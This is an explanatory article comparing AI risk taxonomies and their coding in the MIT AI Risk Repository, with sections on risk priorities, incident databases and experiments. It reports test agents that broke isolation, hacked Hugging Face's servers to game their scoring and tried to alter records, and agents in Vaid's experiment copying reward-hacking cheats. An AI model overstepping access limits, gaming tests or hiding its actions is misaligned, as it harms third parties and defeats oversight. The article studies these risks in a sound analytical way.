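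The team counts a risk as intentional if it is an "expected outcome from pursuing a goal", which is wider than the everyday meaning. If a factory owner knows that the smoke will make the neighbours ill but would prefer that it didn't, the illness is still intentional under this definition. So are the deaths that a paperclip-making AI foresees and ignores. The definition suits AI systems fairly well, because someone classifying a risk does not have to decide whether a machine can want something. It works less well for companies, because it puts a firm that tolerates a known side effect in the same category as a terrorist.

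Finally, the team had to define deployment. They counted a product as deployed once end users, and not only developers, were using it. If a hospital tries a new system on a single ward, for example, the system is deployed because the nurses there are end users. The definition is less helpful when a company uses its own unreleased AI for its daily work, because the developers are the users.

### How the risks fell into the categories

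The Causal Taxonomy has three questions with three options each, which makes 27 combinations. The table gives the share of coded risks in each combination, using figures from the 2026 article. The letters show roughly where the team's first mapping placed Yampolskiy's eight cells.

| Timing | Entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Other intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-deployment** | Human | 2% (a) | 3% (c) | under 2% |
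| | AI | under 2% | 2% (g) | under 2% |
| | Other | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% (e) |
| **Post-deployment** | Human | 18% (b) | 4% (d) | 3% |
| | AI | 5% | 14% (h) | 9% |
| | Other | 2% | 2% | 4% (f) |
| **Other timing** | Human | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| | AI | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| | Other | under 2% | 2% | 8% |

The lettered combinations cover a little under half of the coded risks. Two of them, deliberate human misuse after release (b) and unintended harm by an AI after release (h), account for 32% by themselves. The 4% at f includes risks whose authors named no cause, so not all of it reflects worry about cosmic rays.

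About 75 risks, or 5%, involve an AI deliberately causing harm after deployment, a category for which the first mapping had no cell. Another 3% involve deliberate harm by an AI with no clear timing. Together, these outnumber the risks the team found for sabotage before release, which Yampolskiy gave its own cell.

The team could code 1,390 of 1,612 risks in the 2025 version and 1,480 of 1,725 in the 2026 version, which is 86% both times. Of the 245 entries it left out in 2026, 136 gave too little information and 87 did not describe a risk at all, such as one that read only "Governance - Regulation". The share coded as "other" also barely changed, from 20% for entity, 31% for intent and 25% for timing in 2025 to 20%, 30% and 25% in 2026. This stability is weak evidence that the categories work, because more than nine-tenths of the entries were the same in both versions.

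Only about half of the coded risks have a definite answer to all three questions. The rest are coded "other" on at least one, but the scheme may not be to blame for most of them. If the three kinds of "other" were unrelated, all three would occur together in about 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 1.5% of risks. They occur together in 8%, over five times as often. The most likely explanation is that the original descriptions of some risks were too vague for any set of categories. One of the team's examples is the phrase "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift", which doesn't indicate when anything goes wrong.

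The team also codes some clearly described risks as "other". Generative models use a great deal of electricity and cooling water both while developers train them and while customers use them, so the team codes the timing of this risk as "other". The code is ambiguous for entity too. The MIT AI Risk Repository's website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes "other" as some other reason or an ambiguous one. The 2026 article adds risks that arise from the interaction between people and an AI, such as, perhaps, a driver who trusts an autopilot too much. Someone who downloads the data and counts the "others" cannot tell a badly described risk from a well-described one with two causes, a problem that a separate code for "both" would easily fix.

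### Would two people give the same codes?

Nobody knows yet whether independent users can apply the categories reliably. *The AI risk repository* reports that its team has not tested this and recommends that someone do so. One reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the rest of the team where that seemed useful. The team did compare judgements when choosing which documents to include, and in a trial two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23. That shows they could recognise a list of risks, which is much easier than deciding whether a risk is intentional.

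Such a test would have to allow for luck. Timing is the clearest case, because 62% of the coded risks are post-deployment. Suppose two people ignored the descriptions and handed out timing codes at random, in the same proportions as the team. They would still agree on

0.13² + 0.62² + 0.25² ≈ 46%

of the risks. Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. If two careful coders agreed on 80% of the timing codes, the corrected score would be (0.80 − 0.46) ÷ (1 − 0.46), or about 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most people would call that respectable. But a full code has three parts, and if the coders agreed on each part 80% of the time, independently, they would give the same full code to only 51% of the risks.

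One reason to expect disagreement is that the team coded each risk as its author had presented it and tried not to infer what the author meant. This keeps the coders' own opinions out but makes the code depend on phrasing. Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on records that include few women, and the tool then ranks women too low. If one author writes, "Developers choose unrepresentative training data," a coder would probably record a human cause before deployment. If another writes, "The system discriminates against women applicants," the coder would probably record an AI cause after deployment, even though the fault and the remedy are the same. The team's own guidance could support either code, since it lists the choice of poor training data among human actions but elsewhere describes an AI that develops biases because its data are incomplete.

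The team suggests that a regulator could use the figures to address risks from human decisions with training requirements and risks from AI systems, 42% of the total, with technical standards. For the hiring tool, the choice would depend on how an author happened to word a sentence.

The timing figures have a similar weakness. Only 13% of the coded risks are pre-deployment, whereas 38 of Landwehr and colleagues' 50 software flaws entered during development. The first figure is based on written descriptions and the second on real flaws, but part of the contrast probably comes from how the team codes timing. It records the stage at which an author presents a risk as occurring. For some authors that will be when the fault is introduced, and for others when somebody is hurt. Yampolskiy's matrix had the same confusion between its rows, and the revision did not remove it.

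Yampolskiy's paper is itself one of the 74 documents, so the team also coded his risks. They coded some as "other" under entity and under intent, but none as "other" under timing, even though he had called the timing distinction "very blurry" for a self-improving AI. By harm, they placed his risks in four of the 24 subdomains: security weaknesses, fraud and manipulation, AIs that pursue their own goals, and lack of capability. They put none under weapons, although his first cell includes robot soldiers, drones and cyberweapons. This is probably because the team gave each risk only its most relevant subdomain, and that cell contains many different kinds of examples.

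### What the percentages count

The percentages measure how often risks appear in the literature, not how likely or serious they are. The 18% share of coded risks that involve deliberate misuse after release may reflect how common misuse is or how easy it is to imagine. Widely discussed risks are also counted more than once. For example, the collection includes three related classifications by the same group at DeepMind, so a risk that appears in all three can add three entries. Long documents also add more entries than short ones. The pre-deployment stage looks less neglected in the team's count by document, because about six in ten documents mention at least one pre-deployment risk.

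The collection is also not a fair sample of writing from the mid-2010s, since all but five of its 74 documents date from after 2020. Turchin and Denkenberger's article was missing from the list in 2025 and still is in 2026. Barrett and Baum's fault tree is missing too. The search may have missed the article because the team looked for "framework", "review" or a form of "taxonomy" in the title, abstract or keywords, and Turchin and Denkenberger called theirs a classification. The team also followed up references and asked experts for suggestions, but neither step added the article. Sotala's 2018 chapter was ineligible because the team excluded book chapters.

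The repository therefore tests only one of the three schemes. No comparable project has used the ladder of AI power or the fault tree to code hundreds of risks, so researchers found faults in Yampolskiy's categories partly because those categories were popular.

The test was also demanding because Yampolskiy had superintelligence largely in mind, while only four of the 74 documents deal mainly with artificial general intelligence. His distinctions between purpose and accident and between before and after release could still be applied to chatbots that leak personal data, but his column headings could not. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, one of nine documents that the team added in December 2025, also keeps intent and entity among the seven attributes it uses to describe a catastrophe, but does not include timing.

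### The break-in at Hugging Face

A case from July 2026 shows how much can depend on the timing code. While OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit known software weaknesses, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. METR is an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total.

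OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had received an impossible task, because the makers of the test had not realised that the weakness in question could not be exploited. These agents looked for another way to get a passing score. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, even though they recognised that this was outside their assignment. The counts are approximate because there was so much material that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

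According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that run Hugging Face's live service and gained access to some internal data.

The case could go in at least three cells of Yampolskiy's matrix. OpenAI made mistakes before release by assigning impossible tasks and failing to isolate the agents, which suggests cell c. The agents also acted without instructions, which suggests the "independently" column. But that column is for changes a system makes to itself, whereas METR describes agents that cooperated and tried to alter the records of what they had done. Cell h includes groups of AIs that are dangerous together though each is safe alone, and METR found that the agents reached some goals none could have reached by itself. However, cell h covers AIs after deployment, and these agents were still being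 tested.

One of Yampolskiy's examples suggests how he would have coded the timing. He classifies an unsafe AI that activists free from its laboratory as post-deployment (cell b), although its makers never intended to deploy it. If leaving the laboratory counts as deployment, the agents were deployed when they reached Hugging Face, regardless of what OpenAI had planned.

The Causal Taxonomy asks for three separate answers, and each is open to argument.

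| Way of describing the break-in | Entity | Intent | Timing | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents chose to attack during a test | AI | Intentional | Pre-deployment | under 2% |
| Agents got out and attacked a working company | AI | Intentional | Post-deployment | 5% |
| OpenAI ran a test that did not contain its agents | Human | Unintentional | Pre-deployment | 3% |
| People and agents brought it about together | Other | Other | Pre-deployment | under 2% |

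The intent code depends on which entity the coder names. The agents broke in deliberately, as a step towards a better score, but nobody at OpenAI wanted them to. The coder must therefore write "intentional" if the named entity is the agents and "unintentional" if it is the company. Neither code covers negligence, the level that Scott and Yampolskiy had added for failures that people could have foreseen. Negligence would be relevant here because OpenAI conceded, according to Axios, that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

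The team's definition of timing points to pre-deployment, because only developers were using the agents. But the agents ran on several models, at least one of which was internal to OpenAI. If another was already on sale, that model had been deployed, even though these copies were running only in a test. The definition doesn't specify whether the timing code applies to a model or to a particular use of it.

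The first description in the table is probably the most natural, but it belongs to one of the least common combinations in the database, with fewer than 30 of the 1,480 risks. Some authors may have had such cases in mind without giving a time, and the team would have coded their timing as "other". Still, the published lists include little about an AI deliberately doing harm before its release. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing before release. Only 7% of the 74 documents cover risks from several AI systems interacting, and the Causal Taxonomy also uses the same code, "AI", for one agent and for 700.

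The protections that are switched on also depend on whether a model is being tested or has been released. OpenAI states in its technical report that its production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. If a company reserves its strongest monitoring for products that customers can reach, its agents are least supervised during the tests meant to find out what they can do. OpenAI is addressing both the human and the AI side of the problem by strengthening the security of its research computers, watching the agents' written reasoning more closely, and changing how it trains its models.

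Hugging Face's servers were exposed from the moment the agents could reach them, whether or not the agents were a product. A coder could record that moment separately from the release date, though for most software the two would coincide. European lawyers disagree about a similar distinction. Some argue that the research exemption in the European Union's AI Act covers tests of this kind. The break-in would then fall outside the Act, even though it harmed a company that had no part in the research.

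## Which dangers deserve attention first

Researchers can classify the pathways to dangerous AI without ranking them, but governments and funders have to decide how much to worry about each. The researchers who devised the classifications gave them different advice. Yampolskiy put deliberate malice first. Turchin and Denkenberger thought people were neglecting narrow and young AI. Barrett and Baum, like most singularitarian writers, concentrated on superintelligence.

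Researchers disagree partly because a danger can come first for being the worst, the soonest, the most likely, or the one that an extra year of work would reduce most. In a household, a fire is worse than a burst pipe and a burst pipe is more likely, but the most useful way to spend the next ten minutes may be changing the smoke alarm battery.

### The case for malice

Yampolskiy put malice first mainly because a malicious designer can deliberately build every other kind of fault into a system. Such a designer can combine mistakes an honest programmer might make, such as misstating an AI's goal or forgetting to make it accept correction, and hide them from the testers. Yampolskiy concluded that such an AI would be the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against.

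He also thought that critics of AI safety research could not dismiss malice as they dismissed accidents. The critics had argued that the feared behaviour would be a side effect of building a system in a particular way, and so might never appear. That argument does not apply if the builder wants the system to be dangerous.

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016), the follow-up to the taxonomy, discusses how someone might create a malevolent AI. It leaves out details that would help an attacker exploit weaknesses defenders could not quickly fix. Much of the rest is the opposite of ordinary safety advice, such as working in secret, avoiding outside oversight and skipping tests. The paper lists eleven kinds of people and organisations that might try to create such an AI, including militaries, corporations, criminals, doomsday cults and psychopaths who want to be remembered in history.

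The list also includes people who deny that AI is risky and therefore ignore precautions. They are careless rather than malicious, but Pistono and Yampolskiy accept that ill-informed designers could produce a malevolent AI by much the same steps as malicious ones. An oversight board that insisted on testing would therefore offer some protection against both groups without having to determine anyone's motives.

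If someone could deliberately cause any failure that could happen by accident, the worst malicious system must be at least as bad as the worst accidental one, but it need not be worse. If an accident with a superintelligence would kill everyone, a murderer with the same superintelligence could not kill more people. Malice makes a clearer difference with weaker systems, because an attacker can choose the target and try again after a failure. For example, an attacker could look for a hospital whose computers lack error-correcting memory, whereas cosmic rays corrupt memory at random.

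The argument also leaves out probability. Yampolskiy did address it in a June 2016 article, *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*, where he considered deliberate acts, engineering mistakes and environmental causes all much more likely than a spontaneous machine rebellion. He did not say which of the three was most likely, but he put malice first because it "will probably have the direst consequences".

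The guesses that Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy made for the fault tree in 2017 give a rough idea of how much probability matters. They put the chance that a seed AI project would end in catastrophe at 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905, or about 25%. A malicious team would presumably not try to contain its AI or give it safe goals. That raises the first two factors to 1 and the total to about 90%. If *m* is the share of projects that are malicious, malice accounts for more of the risk than accident only if

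*m* × 0.905 > (1 − *m*) × 0.254,

which means that *m* must be above 22%. On these numbers a malicious project is more than three times as dangerous as an honest one, but accidents remain the larger danger unless more than about one project in five is malicious.

Yampolskiy's reply to the critics also has limits, because it works only against those who accept that very powerful AI is possible and trust engineers to build it well. It will not persuade those who doubt that anyone, including a criminal, can build a superintelligence.

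### Means, motives and control

Militaries, governments and corporations have the money to build a powerful AI, but they mostly want power or profit, which would be worth little in a ruined world. Most people who might want a catastrophe, such as members of a doomsday cult, could not build such a system themselves and would probably have to use somebody else's. The developers of the strongest systems therefore have a good deal of control over what malicious people can do, because they decide who gets access and how well to guard their software against theft.

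Publishing the software weakens this control. Pistono and Yampolskiy distrusted secret code because it lets a malicious project escape scrutiny. But they conceded that open code could help people without much technical skill turn a safe AI into a malevolent one, and they did not know how to prevent this. Yampolskiy thought little could be done about deliberate misuse once AI was widespread, or before governments made creating malevolent AI a crime. Such a law might deter a thief, but it is unlikely to deter a cult whose members expect to die with everyone else.

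A malicious owner also needs an AI that obeys. The table shows possible outcomes for an AI powerful enough to take over the world.

| What the owner wants | The AI shares the owner's goal | The AI has some other goal |
|---|---|---|
| To benefit people | No catastrophe from this cause | Accidental catastrophe |
| To rule the world | Dictatorship | The owner loses control along with everyone else |
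| To destroy the world | Deliberate catastrophe | Catastrophe is still possible |

If nobody can reliably align an AI, a would-be dictator has the same problem as an honest developer and may be the AI's first victim. Someone who wants to kill everyone depends less on the AI's obedience since, by Omohundro's argument, an AI with almost any ambitious goal might treat people as an obstacle. Ordinary criminals need even less obedience, because a program that writes fraudulent emails is useful to them even if one in ten makes no sense.

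Better alignment moves AI systems from the right-hand column of the table to the middle one. This protects people from the mistakes of well-meaning owners but gives a dictator a better tool. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks and that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly make such misuse more likely, although alignment need not do so in principle. They recommend reducing the risk of misuse through robustness, methods that keep an AI under control, and especially good governance. A government that funded only alignment research would reduce the risk from misaligned AI but possibly increase the risk of misuse.

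### Nearer and neglected dangers

Turchin and Denkenberger found the neglect of dangers from narrow and young AI "especially worrying" because those dangers would come sooner and aligning a superintelligence would not remove them. They described as "orphaned" some dangers that somebody had once written about but current researchers no longer discussed. A danger might be orphaned because it was unfashionable or because groups of researchers were in conflict.

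A later danger can matter more than an earlier one. Suppose narrow AI has a 2% chance of ending civilisation in the next ten years and superintelligence has a 10% chance in the ten years after that. The chance of surviving both is 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88%. Removing the earlier danger would raise it to 90%, while removing the later one would raise it to 98%. It may still make sense to work on the earlier danger first because there is less time to prevent it, provided ten years are enough to deal with the later one.

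Turchin and Denkenberger's point about alignment is convincing for narrow AI. A virus that does what its author wants has no alignment problem, and the remedies are computer security and police work. The point is less convincing for young AI. Better final goals might not change how an AI behaves while it fights for survival, but alignment research also includes making an AI accept correction and shutdown. An AI that accepted both would have no reason to escape.

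Many of their narrow AI cases, including the virus designed for maximum damage, also depend on malicious people. They set aside the question of who would create such a virus, saying only that there has never been a shortage of people who write viruses. Their advice on narrow AI therefore overlaps with Yampolskiy's.

The mid-2010s complaint that deliberate harm was neglected is now partly out of date, since deliberate human misuse after release is the most common category in MIT's AI Risk Repository. The repository still contains very little about AIs that deliberately cause harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, so the warning about systems escaping early was more far-sighted.

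### Accidents, catastrophic and ordinary

Yudkowsky puts accidents first on the grounds that few people would knowingly destroy the world. This argument is strongest when only a few organisations can build or use a dangerous AI. Suppose that one person in ten million would destroy the world if given the means. If 10,000 people have the means, there is about a 0.1% chance that one of them would do it. If a billion people have the means, about a hundred of them would.

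Barrett and Baum chose superintelligence because of the attention it had received, and did not claim that it was the most urgent danger. Their fault tree includes the possibility that an adversary, such as a rogue team member or a competing project, defeats the attempt to make an AI's goals safe. The tree has no probabilities, so it does not show how likely this is compared with honest errors.

There is also little detailed modelling of a sudden loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* observes that discussions of it tend to pay less attention to concrete scenarios, and illustrates its own model with a fictitious one. The danger could still be large, but the lack of modelling makes it hard to compare with others.

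Six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley also put accidents first, but in ordinary machine learning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office cleaning robot:

- The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
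- It switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess. This is reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in how people measure success.
- It throws away things that people wanted to keep, because it cannot ask about every object.
- It experiments with new ways of cleaning and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It uses methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

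Amodei and colleagues thought that researchers could study accidents productively without discussing superintelligence, which often led to vague speculation. They mentioned the use of AI to attack people only briefly, under "abuse", in a list of related problems. Their focus on accidents reflects what researchers could test at the time. That is a good reason for a machine learning laboratory to begin with accidents, though a police force could reasonably begin with abuse. They acknowledged that the risk of larger accidents was harder to judge. Their programme reduces that risk only if methods that stop a robot from breaking a vase also work on far more capable systems. Even for ordinary systems, the technical definitions may leave out some difficulties, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) looks for by comparing three of the problems with real cases.

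Other researchers object to the choice between malice and accident. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, thinks AI will probably give some group of people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources they do not care about. Nobody in this case intends harm, and the AI may do just what its users ask. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that most of the existential risk from AI is "structural", as with climate change, because competition leads developers to cut corners on safety. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. If Krueger is right, the most valuable measure may be a rule that binds all the competitors, since it would reduce the danger of both deliberate and accidental harm.

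### What the incident records show

Real incidents offer a partial check on these views. The AI Incident Database collects reports, largely from the news, of harm or near harm involving AI. It held 1,366 incidents in March 2026 (*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). The database hosts several coding schemes, including MIT's Causal Taxonomy, but none covers every incident (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). A language model applies the MIT scheme, using a tool that *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced as a proof of concept. In July 2026, the database's own page gave codes for 988 incidents.

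| Question | Most common code | Second | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which entity caused it? | AI: 699 (71%) | Human: 281 (28%) | 8 (1%) |
| Was it intentional? | Unintentional: 560 (57%) | Intentional: 416 (42%) | 12 (1%) |
| When did it arise? | Post-deployment: 958 (97%) | Pre-deployment: 22 (2%) | 8 (1%) |

Accidents slightly outnumber deliberate harm. The entity codes are harder to interpret. Even if every incident with a human cause and all eight "other" cases were intentional, at least 127 intentional incidents would still have AI as the cause. The tool probably often labeled the AI as the cause when a person had used it, for example to make a fake video, since AI systems are unlikely to have set out to harm people 127 times. If so, the 28% figure understates the human share.

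By type of harm, the database puts 283 incidents under malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, such as impersonating someone for money or making humiliating sexual images, account for 193. Another 84 involve disinformation, surveillance or influence at scale, the category that would include most state propaganda. If each incident has only one subcategory, 6 remain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Of the 261 incidents under AI failures, 253 involve systems that were not capable or reliable enough. On the same assumption, that leaves 8 for all the other subcategories, including AIs that pursue their own goals. Criminal and political misuse of AI is therefore common, but at most 14 of the 988 incidents belong to the subcategories most closely related to the catastrophes these authors feared.

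In the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which displays the results of the automated coding, the shares of intentional and human-caused incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The share of fraud and manipulation also rose, while the share caused by unreliable systems fell. Yampolskiy's view would lead one to expect these trends as AI becomes more widely available. But reporting is voluntary, and journalists may have become more interested in fake videos and less in chatbots that make mistakes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that the counts are best read as a lower bound because so many harms go unreported.

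The coding has had only a small test. In the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts coded ten incidents independently and then agreed on the right answers. On the causal questions, all eight language models matched those answers more often than the two experts had matched each other. A planner comparing a thousand scams with one near-disaster most needs to know how severe the harm was. On severity, however, the experts' agreement with each other scored only 0.31, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

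None of the recorded incidents was a global catastrophe, but that is weak evidence about how likely one is. If something has not happened in *n* independent cases, the upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* gives a total of 1,600 incidents, so the limit is 3/1,600, or about one catastrophe per 530 incidents. The data therefore cannot rule out an appalling rate. They are even weaker evidence about whether the first catastrophe would be a crime or an accident.

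### Two experiments

Experiments can test particular steps of a pathway. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps unskilled people do laboratory work that might be misused. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters.

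Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did get further through the intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

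The result is evidence against the fear that the AI of mid-2025 could turn almost any novice into a capable virologist. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists or state laboratories, which may be better at recognising a wrong answer and asking the right follow-up question. The participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the whole project would be harder than the trial. However, models have improved greatly since 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

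Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a danger that requires neither a malicious person nor a superintelligence. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it. The experiment examined in real systems the same kind of reward hacking that the example of the imaginary cleaning robot had illustrated ten years earlier.

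In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents saw a shared record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share who cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept that share to 12%.

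Some results were more encouraging. All 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. The model Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also notes that most of the experiments began with a planted cheat and that every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. An agent that copies a trick to pass a test would not necessarily copy an attack on a power station.

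The experiments show that developers can miss a danger if they test agents one at a time, which supports Turchin and Denkenberger's decision to give interactions between agents a separate column. The experiments only partly support the accident view, because the planted cheater could represent either an agent with a bug or one controlled by a saboteur, and the other agents would have the same reason to copy it in both cases.

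### What would settle the order

If two catastrophes would do equal harm, the one to work on first is the one where a given amount of effort removes more risk:

risk removed = probability of the catastrophe × share of that probability the effort eliminates.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% from accidents and 2% from malice. If a year of alignment research eliminated a twentieth of the accident risk, it would lower that risk by 0.5 percentage points. If spending the same money on guarding AI models against theft eliminated half of the risk from malice, it would lower that risk by 1 point. Malice would then deserve attention first, even though it is the less likely danger, at least until somebody has taken the easy precautions. Nobody has reliable values for these four numbers, but some evidence would narrow the estimates.

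For accidents, the most useful evidence is in developers' records. News reports usually show that something went wrong but rarely explain why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers have poor incentives to share what they learn. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. If regulators also required a consistent analysis of causes and included near misses, researchers could see how often agents get past their restrictions and how far they go before someone stops them.

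To assess the danger from malice, researchers could repeat Hong and colleagues' trial with current models, more participants and people of different skill levels. Yampolskiy's case would be stronger if the models helped novices a lot, because there are far more novices than experts. If they helped only experts, it would be more important to watch a small number of laboratories. Developers could also publish how often they catch users attempting serious attacks, which would help show how many people have the motive.

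Researchers could also measure whether the techniques that make a model more obedient make it more useful to criminals, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suspect. If they do, developers would need stronger protection against misuse before improving alignment further. Otherwise, work on alignment could continue without making malicious use more dangerous.

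## What the schemes added to singularitarian writing

Singularitarian writers had been listing ways for an AI to go wrong for more than a decade before Yampolskiy drew his matrix, and most of the dangers in the academic schemes had already been described. The schemes added more in how they arranged those dangers, since none of the best-known earlier lists sorted them by cause or joined them in a fault tree.

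### Earlier lists

Yudkowsky's *HUMOR* (2003), a message to the SL4 mailing list, contained a "Friendly AI Critical Failure Table" for players of the role-playing game GURPS. Friendly AI was the community's name for a superintelligence that acts for humanity's good. In some role-playing games, a player who fails very badly at a task rolls dice to find out which disaster follows, as the forum post *AI Alignment Critical Failure Table* explains. Players using Yudkowsky's table added up the rolls of three ten-sided dice, which gives 28 possible results, from 3 to 30.

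Another forum post, *Humor*, reproduces the rules that went with the table. They rate AI as a "Hard" skill, seed AI as "Very Hard" and friendly AI as "Ridiculously Hard". A player who succeeds brilliantly at ordinary AI rolls again and may create a seed AI without planning to. The joke reflected the community's serious worry that a powerful AI would be easier to build than a safe one.

Turchin and Denkenberger listed the table among earlier work and called it "humorous but frightening". Some of the table's results closely resemble those in their own article.

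| Roll | Chance | Yudkowsky's joke (2003) | Turchin and Denkenberger's danger (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | The AI grants every spoken request literally | An AI takes its orders literally |
| 4 | 0.3% | The AI moves humanity into a virtual world based on a random novel, TV show or video game | An AI learns human values from *Game of Thrones* and builds a world to match |
| 5 | 0.6% | The AI gives votes to animals, plants and complex machines | An AI counts animals, computers or aliens as "humans" |
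| 20 | 6.3% | The AI works for an hour and then stops responding | A ruling AI halts |

The percentages come from the dice and do not estimate the risks of real AI. The most likely results, at 7.5% each, are an AI that explodes and injures everyone within 30 metres, and one that promises to fill the Earth with tiny machines in seven minutes, after which nothing happens. Every result follows from an attempt to build a friendly AI, so the table does not cover saboteurs, criminals or armies.

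Sotala's *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening: Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligences* (2010) came closest to Yampolskiy's title. Sotala wrote it as a visiting fellow at the institute that later became MIRI. The paper covers four kinds of advantage an AI might have over people: faster hardware, better ways of reasoning, other benefits of being software, and weaknesses in people themselves. For example, an AI could copy itself onto many computers, which it might buy or hijack. People would also find the AI hard to predict, because they tend to imagine other minds as human.

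Sotala's hardware argument starts from an estimate that a detailed simulation of a human brain would need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations per second, although the brain performs only about 10¹¹. If researchers learned from the simulation how to do the same thinking efficiently, they could run the efficient version on the same computer. Sotala calculated that it might do 25 years of thinking in about eight seconds. That is about 100 million times faster than the brain, the speed-up that a computer performing 10¹⁹ operations per second would provide.

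*Godseed* (Özkural, 2014) sorts AIs by their goals. Özkural thought that the friendly AI approach put too much faith in humanity, because corrupt people would exploit an obedient AI. The paper therefore lists eleven goals that do not centre on people, from spreading life and culture through the universe to accumulating capital, intended to be in order of increasing risk. Even an AI with the first goal might "decimate humans to heal the earth".

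Özkural's order is hard to defend. It ranks a "human-like AI" (sixth), which might turn out like Gandhi, as more dangerous than an AI that maximises intelligence (third), which by Özkural's own account would consume all the energy and matter in the solar system.

Turchin's list came from within the community. He presented it in Russian at a LessWrong meetup in Moscow in June 2015 and posted it on the forum in English as *A Map* (2015). He arranged the failures by the AI's stage of development: before it starts to improve itself, during its takeoff, and after it has taken over the world. Turchin said that some of the ideas were his own and that most came from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, one chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ben Goertzel's blog and a Russian-language blog called hitthelimit. IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, reprinted the post that July with "55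 ways we can be obliterated" in the title.

### The claim to be first

Yampolskiy believed his paper was the first systematic classification of pathways. He mentioned Özkural and Turchin as predecessors, but considered Özkural's paper a survey of goals and Turchin's map a review of undesirable behaviours. He did not cite Sotala's 2010 paper, although he and Sotala had recently written a long survey together.

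The two papers have similar titles but explain different things. Sotala's pathways explain how an AI could become too powerful to control. Sotala only briefly discusses why such an AI would do harm, noting that even harmless-looking goals can come to conflict with human interests. Yampolskiy's pathways explain how a system comes to have harmful properties. Sotala's categories would not distinguish an AI built by a saboteur from an equally fast one built by an honest programmer. Yampolskiy's matrix covers a weak medical AI with a reversed sign in its objective, but Sotala's list does not, because that AI has no advantage over people. In Barrett and Baum's tree, Sotala's advantages would help explain how an AI gains the power to dominate the world, and many of Yampolskiy's causes would help explain why it acts unsafely.

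Turchin's map is a more serious challenge to the claim. It appeared months before Yampolskiy's paper and was clearly an attempt at a systematic classification. Its stages also resemble Yampolskiy's timing axis, and Turchin and Denkenberger later described Yampolskiy's matrix as similar to their own table but with "lower resolution". However, Turchin's post describes the map as arranged only by stage, while Yampolskiy also classified systems by who or what had made them dangerous.

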